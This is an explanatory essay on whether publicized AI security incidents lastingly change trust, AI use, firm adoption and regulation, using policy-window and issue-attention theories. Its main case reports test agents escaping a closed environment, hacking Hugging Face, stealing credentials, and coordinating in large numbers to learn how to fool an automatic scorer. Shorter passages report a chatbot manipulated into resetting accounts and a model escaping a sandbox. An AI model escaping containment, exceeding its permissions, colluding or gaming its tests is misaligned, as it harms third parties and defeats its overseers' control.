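# How publicized AI security incidents affect trust, adoption and regulation

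## What a publicized AI security incident is and what it might change

An AI security incident is an event with actual effects in which someone exploits an AI system, or in which an AI system leaks data, enters computers or takes other actions without permission. A weakness that a researcher finds and reports before anyone uses it does not count. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, makes the same distinction in its policy paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, which uses "AI incident" only for actual harm and "AI hazard" for potential harm. AI failures are a broader category that includes every reported harmful error by an AI system, including the many that don't breach anyone's security, such as a chatbot's wrong advice about a medicine.

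An incident is publicized when people outside the organizations involved learn of it. That can be months after the event, and until then it cannot change what the public thinks or lawmakers do.

### Three kinds of incident

In some AI security incidents, people exploit an AI system. In June 2026, hackers got Meta's AI support chatbot to give them access to Instagram accounts, including the dormant Obama White House page and the beauty retailer Sephora's account, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The chatbot reset the login details without checking who was asking.

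People may also use an AI system to attack others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organizations, and had succeeded at a few. This meets the definition because the owners of the computers had not permitted the access, even though the hackers using Claude wanted it.

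An AI system may also take unpermitted actions that no person asked for. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out a long task step by step on its own) got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Australians heard about it only in September, from their prime minister, Anthony Albanese. He said the agent was not believed to have reached personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

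Officials sometimes divide AI incidents into two categories. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposed one category for attacks on AI systems and another for harm from misuse or malfunction. The second category includes both a spy who directs a chatbot and an agent that breaks into a system unprompted. This grouping may suit the people who respond to incidents, but it is less useful for studying public reactions. Newspaper readers can blame the spy for the misuse, whereas if an agent acts unprompted, they can blame mainly its developer.

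### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could attack software. For the tests, it had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products and run the models in a closed environment without open internet access. Agents running on the models escaped that environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents took credentials and some internal data. Nobody had told them to do this, and they were trying to cheat to pass the test.

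The public learned about this incident in stages, and some of the details changed what kind of incident it appeared to be. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a break-in that an autonomous AI agent had carried out from start to finish. The company did not know whose agent it was or which model powered it, and it described an "attacker" not bound by any usage policy. Readers would have pictured criminals with an AI tool. On July 20, when the public still did not know who owned the agent, *Hugging Face Confirms Data Breach Caused by Autonomous AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) covered the event for a security trade magazine as a data breach.

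A day later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the break-in and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". The company had only just found out. On July 17, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026) recounts this detail, which emerged five weeks later, in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's announcement set off what Fortune (2026) called a wave of concern throughout the AI world.

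Much was still missing from the companies' accounts. Three days after the admission, neither company had given the exact date of the attack, as Forlini (2026) noted in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. On July 27 Hugging Face said the attack had run from July 9 to July 13. The next day OpenAI added that the models had also entered accounts on four other services. Another revision reduced the reported scope of the incident. After reports that the agents had got into the systems of Modal Labs, a cloud company, Hugging Face clarified that they had entered an application belonging to one of Modal's customers and that Modal's own infrastructure was sound. Forlini (2026) reported this correction in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

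The scale of the incident became public on August 26, after staff from METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of advanced AI, had spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, against OpenAI's intention. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* suggests that the public had until then thought only one or two agents were involved. OpenAI had first said the agents were looking for the test's answers, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how its automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

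These figures are estimates. The investigators concentrated on a single week, left much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and gave OpenAI the right to remove non-public information. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The margin of error hardly matters for public reaction, because "hundreds of agents" is different news from "two models" whatever the exact count.

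OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), appeared the same day. It called the event a "warning shot" and traced the first signs of trouble to May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was less flattering. It led with the fact that an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, and that on June 27, after a security alert, the staff on call had judged that the test could continue. After these disclosures, a company that had looked surprised in July looked careless by the end of August.

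More incidents then became public. In early September, Reuters exposed one on a German wiki forum that OpenAI had not disclosed, and the company had to respond (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). On September 17, OpenAI published six more cases under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The Medicare case followed within a week. By September 26, the company had warned more than 100 organizations about its agents' activity (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*). By mid-October, its public list had 19 cases. Most of them dated from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

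OpenAI also changed its view of the event. It writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue and only later as a case of misalignment, meaning AI behavior that departs from what the developers intended.

It is therefore hard to define "before" and "after" the incident. A poll conducted from July 17 to July 20 would measure reactions to what looked like a crime committed with AI. The same questions on July 22 would measure reactions to a company that had lost control of its own models, and by September the answers would also reflect the missed warnings and the other cases. Even reference works can mislead on the date. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry written by software for the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, is dated July 21. A researcher who relied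 on that date would place the first five days of publicity in the "before" period.

### Four outcomes that can move separately

People who say that an incident "damaged confidence in AI" may mean any of four things. Trust is a person's stated willingness to rely on an AI system, or on the company or government responsible for it. Use by individuals is what people do with AI, which may differ from what they tell pollsters. Adoption by firms is what organizations buy, install and use. Regulatory attention is the time lawmakers and regulators spend on AI and the action they take, through hearings, bills, investigations, lawsuits and laws.

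Suppose an accountant reads about the Hugging Face incident and tells a pollster that she trusts AI companies less than she did. She still uses her AI assistant that day as usual, because it drafts a client letter in a minute and the news had nothing to do with that task. Her firm, which has paid for the assistant until next summer, restricts what it can access and orders a second AI product to watch the network for intruders. Her senator calls for a hearing. Her trust has fallen and her use hasn't changed, while the firm's adoption and regulatory attention have both increased. If the firm had banned the assistant instead, her use of it at work would have dropped to zero however much she trusted it.

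The security officer's purchase is plausible. Hugging Face detected and reconstructed the July break-in largely with AI tools, and it advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before they need one. News of an incident can therefore give companies a reason to buy more AI even as it gives them a reason to fear it.

An incident may also damage trust in one thing but not another. Someone may think worse of OpenAI but not of AI in general, or may lose faith in a government that learned of a break-in months late while still relying on the chatbot on their phone. Regulatory attention also varies in degree. A subpoena, such as the one Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI by late August, takes far less political effort than a statute.

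### Why cause is hard to show

An incident caused a change only if the change would not have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the incident, so the usual substitute is to compare before and after. Suppose that 40% of people say in early June that they trust AI companies, and 34% say so in early September. If trust was already falling by a point a month, three of those six points would have been lost anyway. The other three reflect the combined effect of everything else that happened over the summer of 2026, including the Instagram hijackings, the Hugging Face break-in, worries about jobs and the campaign for the US midterm elections. In the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta also said that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. A fall in trust in Anthropic that August might therefore be spillover, meaning that people extended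 their judgment of OpenAI to a company that had no part in the break-in, or it might be a response to Anthropic's own admission.

Product launches make user totals especially hard to interpret, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, in the same month as the break-in. A new model attracts users, so the total could stay flat even if the incident drove others away. User totals could also overstate the loss of trust. OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, while it re-examined its safety practices, and a customer waiting for Astra would be missing from the total without having lost any trust.

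Share prices react within hours, but it is still hard to separate the effect of an incident from other causes. After the Instagram hijackings, Meta's shares fell by more than 5%, and the Reuters account in Inside Retail attributes the fall to the hack. It also says investors were already worried about Meta's spending on AI, which the company had said could reach $145 billion for infrastructure. We can't tell from a single fall in the price how much was due to the chatbot incident and how much to worries about spending.

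Public concern about AI may also increase the number of publicized incidents. Editors have more reason to cover AI failures when their readers already worry about AI, and companies under scrutiny disclose more. OpenAI set up its public list of cases in response to the Hugging Face affair, so the July publicity partly caused the run of disclosures in September and October. A chart of publicized incidents and public concern would show both rising, but not which was causing the other. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read about an AI failure or something else. But they have no control over who hears about the Hugging Face affair, and it is hard to reproduce in a questionnaire what people do over months with their own work and money at stake.

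This evidence is uncertain, and there are two views of what incidents do. One is that a dramatic incident alerts the public and lawmakers to a danger they had ignored, leaving lower trust, more cautious use and new rules. The other is that attention soon moves elsewhere, and people and firms keep using AI much as before because they find it useful.

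## The case that incidents bring lasting change

People who expect incidents to bring lasting change argue that lawmakers can attend to only a few problems at once. Experts may warn of a danger for years while legislatures deal with budgets, crime and schools. A shocking event can make that danger a priority for a few months, and if someone has a remedy ready, it can become law. The law then stays in force after the news coverage stops. Political scientists who study how governments choose what to work on developed this reasoning long before anyone worried about AI agents.

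### Kingdon's policy window

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, gave the classic account in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy*. He described three "streams" of activity that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, officials and voters come to see a situation as a problem that government should fix. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster* that this can result from worsening statistics, poor results from an existing program or a sudden crisis. In the policy stream, specialists write proposals and argue over whether they would work, often long before anyone in power is interested. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and lawmakers' sense of the public mood.

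A "policy window" is a short period when lawmakers recognize a problem, a workable proposal exists, and the political mood favors passing it. Suppose a state senator has a bill that would make AI developers hire outside auditors. Experts think the draft is workable, but the legislature sees no reason to hurry and the bill sits in committee. Then an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers. Colleagues who had never thought about AI agents now want to act, and they can vote on the senator's bill. In a neighboring state where nobody has drafted anything, legislators have to write a bill first, and they may turn to another emergency, such as a hurricane, before they finish. The senator's bill could still fail if voters have just elected a governor who campaigned against regulating AI.

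Kingdon called people like this senator "policy entrepreneurs". In the definition that Mintrom (2019) quotes, they invest time, energy, reputation and sometimes money in the hope of a future return. Kingdon wrote that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", as quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*. So the readiness condition, that an event helps only those who prepared for it, is part of the theory itself and not a concession to critics.

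Later scholars divided the policy window in two. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes a version with an "agenda window", which produces a proposal that the government takes seriously, and a "decision window", in which the proposal's backers must find the votes. A hearing on AI agents would therefore be evidence that lawmakers are paying attention, but the harder task of passing a proposal would remain.

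### Birkland's focusing events

Thomas Birkland, who studies disaster policy, asked which events create opportunities for policy change. In his definition, quoted by DeLeo and colleagues, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It harms a particular place or community, or reveals that one could be harmed in the future. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time, so officials and companies have little chance to settle on an explanation first.

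OpenAI's admission on July 21, 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face fits most of Birkland's definition. It was sudden and unprecedented, and Congress and the public learned of it at the same time. It fits the criterion of concentrated harm least well, since the main victim was a website for software developers. But the definition also counts possible future harm, which was what alarmed people about the break-in.

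Birkland uses the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether an event will have much effect. An event can expose a failure of existing policy and so give organized groups a reason to act. After an oil spill, for example, an environmental group that has complained about tankers for a decade has pictures of oiled beaches, and reporters want to hear from it. According to Signé, Birkland found that the effect depends on whether the public already cares about the subject, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organized groups are ready to mobilize.

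Opponents can mobilize as well. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings in the United States, which get a great deal of attention but seldom lead to new policy. On such divisive issues, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem to leave less room for the other's. The same review cites research showing that a single event tends not to open a window for policy change. Instead, experience accumulates over several events, including events in neighboring jurisdictions. If that is right, the July break-in and the further disclosures about OpenAI's agents from late August onward may together have mattered more than the break-in would have alone.

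A new law may change little. Legislators can respond to a disaster by giving more money to the programs that failed to prevent it. DeLeo and colleagues therefore distinguish passing a law from learning, which happens when policymakers use what the event revealed to choose better policy tools or rethink the cause of the problem.

### How an oil spill became a law

On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil. Seventeen months later, the United States enacted the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. People who believe that focusing events change policy often cite this case. In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) credits public outrage over the spill with ending a fourteen-year deadlock.

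The proposals behind the Act were much older than the spill. Walter Jones, who chaired the House committee that kept producing them, recounts their history in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (1989). The earliest was H.R. 14862, which the committee approved in 1976. It would have created a $200 million fund, paid for by a fee on each barrel of oil, to clean up spills and compensate victims when the spiller's liability ran out. It died when Congress adjourned that October. Its successor, H.R. 6803, passed the House in 1977 by 322 votes to 59, but the Senate passed its own bill, S. 2083, only ten days before the session ended, too late to reconcile the two. H.R. 85 passed the House in 1980 by 288 to 11 but went no further. More bills followed through the 1980s, including H.R. 3278, H.R. 1232 and H.R. 1632 in the House and S. 2799 in the Senate.

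According to Jones, a dispute over preemption, or whether the federal law should override the states' own liability laws and cleanup funds, repeatedly stopped them. The Reagan administration also opposed the bill from 1981 until it changed its position in 1984.

Congress passed no comprehensive oil spill law in those years, despite several large spills. The Argo Merchant leaked about 8.5 million gallons off Nantucket in December 1976, and the Amoco Cadiz lost 68 million gallons off France in 1978. In 1979 a well in the Gulf of Mexico began a spill more than ten times the size of the later one in Alaska. After toxic waste turned up beneath homes at Love Canal, in New York State, Congress shifted its attention to hazardous waste. Supporters attached the oil provisions to the waste bill, but negotiators dropped them before it became law in 1980.

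By 1989 Congress had already approved a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel to finance a fund, on condition that a law setting up the fund passed by the end of 1990. Jones introduced the next version of the bill, H.R. 1465, on March 16, 1989, eight days before the spill. Three more ships spilled oil in American waters within two days that June, according to *30 Years Ago*, a timeline from NOAA, the US government's ocean and weather agency. The House passed the bill in November by 375 to 5.

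The bill then stalled again. *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* (Crow, 1990) reported in June 1990 that little had happened since negotiators began reconciling the House and Senate versions, and that recent tanker accidents off New York and Galveston might prompt lawmakers to act. Both chambers approved the final text without a dissenting vote, and President George H.W. Bush signed it on August 18. His signing statement (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990) listed new standards for building and crewing ships, emergency planning, higher penalties and a $1 billion fund.

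The law might have passed without the spill, given the tax and its deadline. But earlier House majorities of more than five to one had not produced a law, and it is hard to see what besides the spill made support unanimous. The spill seems to have made lawmakers treat a text they already had as urgent.

Other disasters led to less change. In one series of polls, the share of Americans who favored building more nuclear plants fell from 57% a month before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 to 46% a month after it. Yet that November the House rejected a six-month pause on new construction permits by 254 votes to 135. Birkland attributes this to the accident's intangible effects and the already polarized politics of nuclear power.

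The votes and polling figures come from Kahn (2007), *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, one of the few systematic tests of the theory. Kahn compared fifteen House votes that followed five disasters, including the Exxon Valdez and Three Mile Island, with the same representatives' votes on other environmental bills. On average, representatives were less likely to support the bills tied to a disaster. Liberals from the Northeast were the most likely to show greater support for them.

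This result counts against the idea that a disaster converts opponents. It is weaker evidence against Kingdon's account, in which a disaster's main effect is to bring a bill to a vote. Kahn also points out that environmentalists may propose bolder bills after a shock, which would lower support even if lawmakers had become more willing to act. The votes studied came from a conservation group's list of key votes, which left out at least one near-unanimous response to Three Mile Island, a 350-to-10 vote for more money to train nuclear inspectors.

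### The "warning shot" argument

The AI version of this reasoning is the argument from warning shots. A warning shot is a failure that frightens people but is limited enough to recover from. Until one happens, researchers who warn that developers could lose control of their systems can only describe a hypothetical failure. Afterward, legislators can name the company, ask what would have prevented the failure, and require that safeguard before a more capable system does greater harm.

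The argument holds only if dangerous weaknesses first show up in mild cases, because there is no warning if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. The mild cases must also be alarming enough to make people act when they have other things to worry about. These conditions are hard to meet together, since the less harm an incident does, the easier it is to ignore.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a warning shot, but the people who made political demands because of it were mostly outside the company. On July 31, 2026, more than 40 organizations and ten individuals, most of them academics, sent Congress an open letter, which the consumer group Public Citizen published as *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The signatories asked Congress to investigate immediately and to examine whether the development and testing of the most advanced models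 need stronger legal safeguards and independent oversight. They also wanted any federal rules to leave states free to adopt stronger ones. The same dispute over preemption held up the oil bills. They argued that experts' warnings had gone unheeded for years, and that Congress had "a narrowing window to act" before a worse disaster forced it to. Many of the signatories were environmental groups, so the incident gave organizations well outside AI policy a reason to act.

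Five state legislators, including Alex Bores of New York, Daniel Didech of Illinois and Scott Wiener of California, made a different request on September 3, after the late-August reports had revealed how many agents took part. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) said the agents' behavior "should serve as a warning shot to us all" and called on the leading developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once. The companies would jointly limit the pace of development until safety research had caught up, and outsiders would be able to verify compliance. The legislators said that the framework would not replace government action, but that the technology was likely to move faster than governments could.

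These legislators closely resemble Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, lists the laws they had already written: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, and Illinois's SB 315 from 2026, the first in the country to require third-party safety audits. A legislator elsewhere could copy any of them. The pacing framework was far less ready because the companies still had to negotiate its terms.

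By July 30, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had also signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework for limiting the speed of AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* connects the petition both with the break-in days earlier and with Anthropic's call the previous month for a verifiable way to pause.

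Some supporters said explicitly that preparation was necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without groundwork laid in advance, it would be too late to coordinate, or only much worse methods would remain. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed the open letter because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis.

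Companies can also prepare for a policy window. In September, Bores complained that technology firms have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### What the view predicts

Signé notes the common criticism that Kingdon's framework is flexible enough to describe almost any outcome afterward. Its supporters can say that the streams met or didn't, depending on whether a law passed. The view is worth testing only if they commit to predictions beforehand.

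People who hold this view should expect trust to stay lower after the news coverage ends, especially trust in the company responsible and in any government that seemed unprepared. The polls around Three Mile Island show how quickly opinion can move, though a poll taken one month later can't show that the change lasted. The prediction that use will also fall is weaker, because Kingdon and Birkland were explaining the behavior of governments rather than customers. It assumes either that people who trust AI less also use it less or that new rules restrict its use. On those assumptions, individuals would hand fewer tasks to AI agents and firms would limit what agents can access.

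This view makes more specific predictions about law. Hearings and bills should increase within weeks of a major incident. Laws should follow mainly where a legislator already had a draft and organized groups to support it, and they should resemble texts that existed before the incident. If states with a ready bill and a committed sponsor did no more than states without them, that would count against the view. A lack of new laws by the end of 2026 would be weaker evidence, since the Oil Pollution Act took almost seventeen months to pass even though drafts had existed for fourteen years. At that pace, a law responding to the Hugging Face incident would pass in December 2027.

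## The case that attention fades and behaviour stays the same

If a law takes until December 2027, its sponsors will need people to care about the Hugging Face break-in for well over a year. The opposing view is that an incident frightens people only for a while. They lose interest once they see what they would have to give up to act on the fear, or once something else frightens them more, and they keep using AI because it is as useful as it was before the news.

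### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The American economist Anthony Downs, in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), asked how long the public would stay interested in pollution. He argued that attention to most domestic problems passes through five stages, which vary in length but almost always come in the same order.

In the pre-problem stage, something is wrong and a few experts may be alarmed, but the public hasn't noticed. Downs thought conditions are usually worse at this stage than when the public takes an interest. AI may be an exception, since developers keep making agents more capable whether or not the public is paying attention.

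The next stage is "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". A dramatic series of events, such as the American riots of 1965 to 1967, makes people aware of the problem. Voters press politicians to claim they can solve it, and for a time most people believe them.

In the third stage, people realize that solving the problem would take a lot of money and require sacrifices from large groups who benefit from the arrangements that partly cause it. Downs gives the example of cars, which cause much of the smog and congestion that people complain about. Millions of Americans still keep buying them because they like being able to get around.

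Interest then declines. Some people get discouraged, others avoid thinking about the subject because they find it threatening, and others get bored. By this time another problem has usually reached the alarm stage and is drawing attention away. The old problem enters the post-problem stage, where it gets little attention apart from occasional revivals.

The petitions and open letters of summer 2026 fit the alarm stage. The third stage would begin when voters and legislators realized how slower AI development would affect them, for example by making them wait longer for better tools.

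Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, and to arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They also are not exciting, or no longer are. Riots held public attention while television showed them every night, and interest dropped when the coverage stopped. AI security incidents fit the first two conditions, because few organizations have suffered break-ins and many people find agents useful. But the story of hundreds of agents exchanging messages about how to cheat on a test is exciting, and new incidents could keep the subject in the news.

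### Incidents that came and went

The newsletter essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (early August 2026) lists earlier AI incidents that should have alarmed people but mostly didn't. Anthropic's report in November 2025 that Chinese state hackers had used Claude made front pages, but the urgency had gone within a month, and Washington's main response was a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. In April, Anthropic disclosed deep inside a 244-page document that its Claude Mythos Preview model had broken out of a closed environment and posted on public web pages without instruction.

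Only the November case looks like Downs's cycle. The Mexican attacks and the Mythos escape never reached the alarm stage, so they show how easily incidents go unnoticed rather than how attention fades. The essay suggests that the July incident drew attention partly because the AI companies themselves said it mattered. Officials did respond. On August 3 the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called in OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its data.

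The public can also lose interest while the cause of an incident is still unclear. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore imagines an AI system that runs intensive care machines and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power outage and another a bad software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, Elmore writes, "much of the public will have moved on from the story". Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks a disaster can still move people if campaigners have taught them beforehand what it would mean. Kingdon makes a similar point about preparation. In the Hugging Face case, the public learned whose agents were responsible after only five days.

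### Why people may keep using AI they distrust

Fading attention can explain why politicians stop acting, but not why someone who is still worried would keep using an AI assistant. One explanation is that the benefit is immediate, while the harm is uncertain and may fall on someone else. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* describes someone who kept eating badly for as long as they felt fine, then changed their diet almost at once after a bad blood test. That test was about the person's own health, whereas most ChatGPT users who read about the break-in learned about an incident at a website they had never visited.

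Leaving also takes effort. A user has to move documents and learn a new product, which may look no safer. An angry OpenAI customer who remembered that Anthropic and Meta had admitted similar break-ins could reasonably conclude that switching would change little besides the provider. Employees may not have the choice if their employer has built the tool into their job.

Repeated reports can also become routine. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened users. In a comment quoted in the discussion of Elmore's essay, the essayist Gwern recalls that people soon treated the threats as a joke and Microsoft treated them as a bug to patch. A near miss can make people more careful, but it can also persuade them that the danger was exaggerated because nothing terrible followed. Gwern compares the second reaction to "normalization of deviance", in which staff get used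 to small faults until several combine to cause a plane crash or a factory explosion.

Some people never accept that there is anything to worry about. *A big week for AI denialism* (2026), a Platformer column by the journalist Casey Newton, describes the replies he got after posting about OpenAI's agents. Some called the break-in a marketing stunt. Others said a model has no intentions, or that it had merely picked up hacker stories from its training data. Newton disputes these arguments and calls them "invitations to stop thinking about AI".

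Several writers expect people to keep using AI because it is useful, despite their misgivings. Graeff (2026), in *The AI Bargain*, predicts that AI will be "just good enough that we won't give it up". MediaPost's *Navigating the AI Say-Do Gap*, a marketing trade press article, describes people who tell a survey that AI disgusts them and five minutes later use it to erase a stranger from a vacation photo. It calls their behavior "a surrender to utility".

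Surveys find that many people worry about AI and still use it. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), an April survey of 1,500 people in the US and Britain, found that 84% of active users had at least two concerns about chatbots and still used them at least weekly. Of those who did not use chatbots, 51% said that even a strong security guarantee would not change their minds. F-Secure sells security products, so it has no obvious reason to play down the importance of security. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports a similar mix of concern and use. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to be more fearful about the future. These surveys don't show the effect of an incident, because people might have used AI even more if they had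 worried less.

### The privacy paradox

Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about a similar pattern they call the "privacy paradox", in which people say they value their privacy highly but give away personal data in return for very little.

*The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) collects the best-known examples of people saying they value privacy but doing little to protect it. In one German experiment, people could buy a DVD from two online stores. One charged a euro less but asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked only for a year of birth and a favorite color. Nearly everyone chose the cheaper store, although 95% had said they were interested in protecting their personal information. In a survey about Gmail, people rated automated scanning of their email 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35% would pay anything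 for a version without it, and half of those would pay no more than about $15 a year.

Some commentators conclude that behaviour reveals what people really value, so governments should regulate privacy less. Others reply that behaviour is a poor guide, because companies manipulate customers and people give too much weight to immediate rewards. Solove, a law professor, thinks that what people say and what they do don't contradict each other, because a survey answer is about privacy in general, whereas a purchase is a decision about a particular risk, such as telling one shop your birthday. He adds that nobody could keep track of what thousands of organizations do with their data, so resignation is rational.

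The same reasoning applies to AI. Someone may fear what AI agents will do to society and also judge, correctly, that asking a chatbot to shorten a memo is safe.

In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) tested whether people disclose data because they give in to temptation or because they don't know the risk. He offered 357 people a $7 Starbucks voucher if he could publish their name and favorite drink on a website, or a $5 voucher if they stayed private. They could choose at once or wait a week for more information about the website. One group had to pay a dollar to wait, and another had to pay a dollar to choose at once. Cofone reasoned that people who feared temptation would pay to commit to privacy early, while people who were unsure of the risk would pay to wait for the information.

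About 14% paid to wait, only slightly more than the 10% who paid to lock in the private voucher. Cofone puts more weight on the finding that the share who waited rose from 22% to 61% when choosing at once cost a dollar. He concludes that uncertainty explains the behavior better than temptation. The experiment doesn't settle the question, though, because many of those people may have waited just for the extra dollar. And since only 22% waited when it was free, that share could not have fallen far when waiting cost money.

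If people keep using an AI product because they can't judge the risk, a detailed public account of a break-in might change what they do. More information will change little if they understand the risk and prefer the convenience.

### When it makes sense to stay

Suppose a freelance bookkeeper has an AI agent that saves her four hours a week. She values her time at $40 an hour, so the agent is worth $8,000 over a fifty-week year, leaving aside the subscription. The main danger is that it leaks her clients' files, which would cost her $50,000 in lost business. Until the summer of 2026 she put the chance of a leak at one in a thousand per year, for an expected loss of $50. After the news about OpenAI's agents, she trusts the company much less and raises her estimate to one in a hundred. The expected loss is now $500, still far below $8,000. She would have to put the chance above 16% for it to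 make sense to stop using the agent.

Moving to a rival would take her twenty hours, worth $800. Even if the rival were half as risky, she would save only $250 a year and need more than three years to recover the cost. But in one hour, worth $40, she can move her most sensitive files to a folder the agent can't open. If that removes four-fifths of the risk, it saves her $400 a year. She moves the files and otherwise works as before.

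A bookkeeper who could not survive a $50,000 loss would be more cautious. Her calculation also leaves out harm to strangers. If the company's agents break into a hospital, she suffers none of the harm, and canceling her subscription would do almost nothing to prevent it. Each user can therefore sensibly stay even when the combined risk to everyone is too high.

### A strong and a weak version

The strong version of this view is that incidents change nothing once the news coverage ends. If so, trust and use should return to their earlier trends, users should leave their settings alone, and firms should keep the same suppliers and spend no more on security than planned. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* gives this view a little support. Americans' overall confidence in AI was 46% in August 2026, almost the same as in late 2024, although Democrats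 and Republicans had switched places as the more confident party.

The weak version is that people respond as the bookkeeper did, changing settings, suppliers and safeguards but not how much they use AI. Trust might stay low for years, a company responsible for an incident might lose customers to rivals, and firms might buy more monitoring software, but total use would continue on its earlier trend.

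Early events favor the weak version. Within a week of OpenAI's admission, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organizations to share open AI models and tools for defending software. Platformer links the launch to frustration that Hugging Face had to use Chinese models against the attack because the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models had limits on their cybersecurity capabilities. Newton regards the alliance mostly as an effort to lobby Washington, so it is better evidence of companies' policy goals than of their purchases.

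If firms restrict what agents can access, that would refute only the strong version. People who expect lasting change also predict these restrictions, so to tell their case from the weak version, researchers need to know whether total use fell below its earlier trend. They also need a deadline, because Downs gave no length for his stages, and his supporters could otherwise always say that the decline in attention is still to come.

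### Institutions that outlast the alarm

Downs's own essay is the main problem for people who cite him to argue that incidents don't matter. He wrote that the institutions and programs created while people are alarmed "almost always persist", and often have some effect after attention has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up early in its "War on Poverty". In 1972 it still existed, though underfunded, when poverty was no longer a central public issue. Downs also thought that a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention and effort on average than one the public hasn't discovered.

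*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this on the US federal government. Peters and Hogwood counted 2,071 times the government created, replaced or abolished an organization between 1933 and 1982, and sorted them by policy area. Activity nearly always had a clear peak decade. In the areas where they compared the periods before and after the peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterward. That figure is rough. Their list of areas where activity rose includes education, though by their own count its peak was in the last decade of the data. The list leaves out housing, where activity was about the same before and after its 1940s peak. They also counted abolitions and reshuffles as activity, so a higher total does not always mean the government was doing more about the problem.

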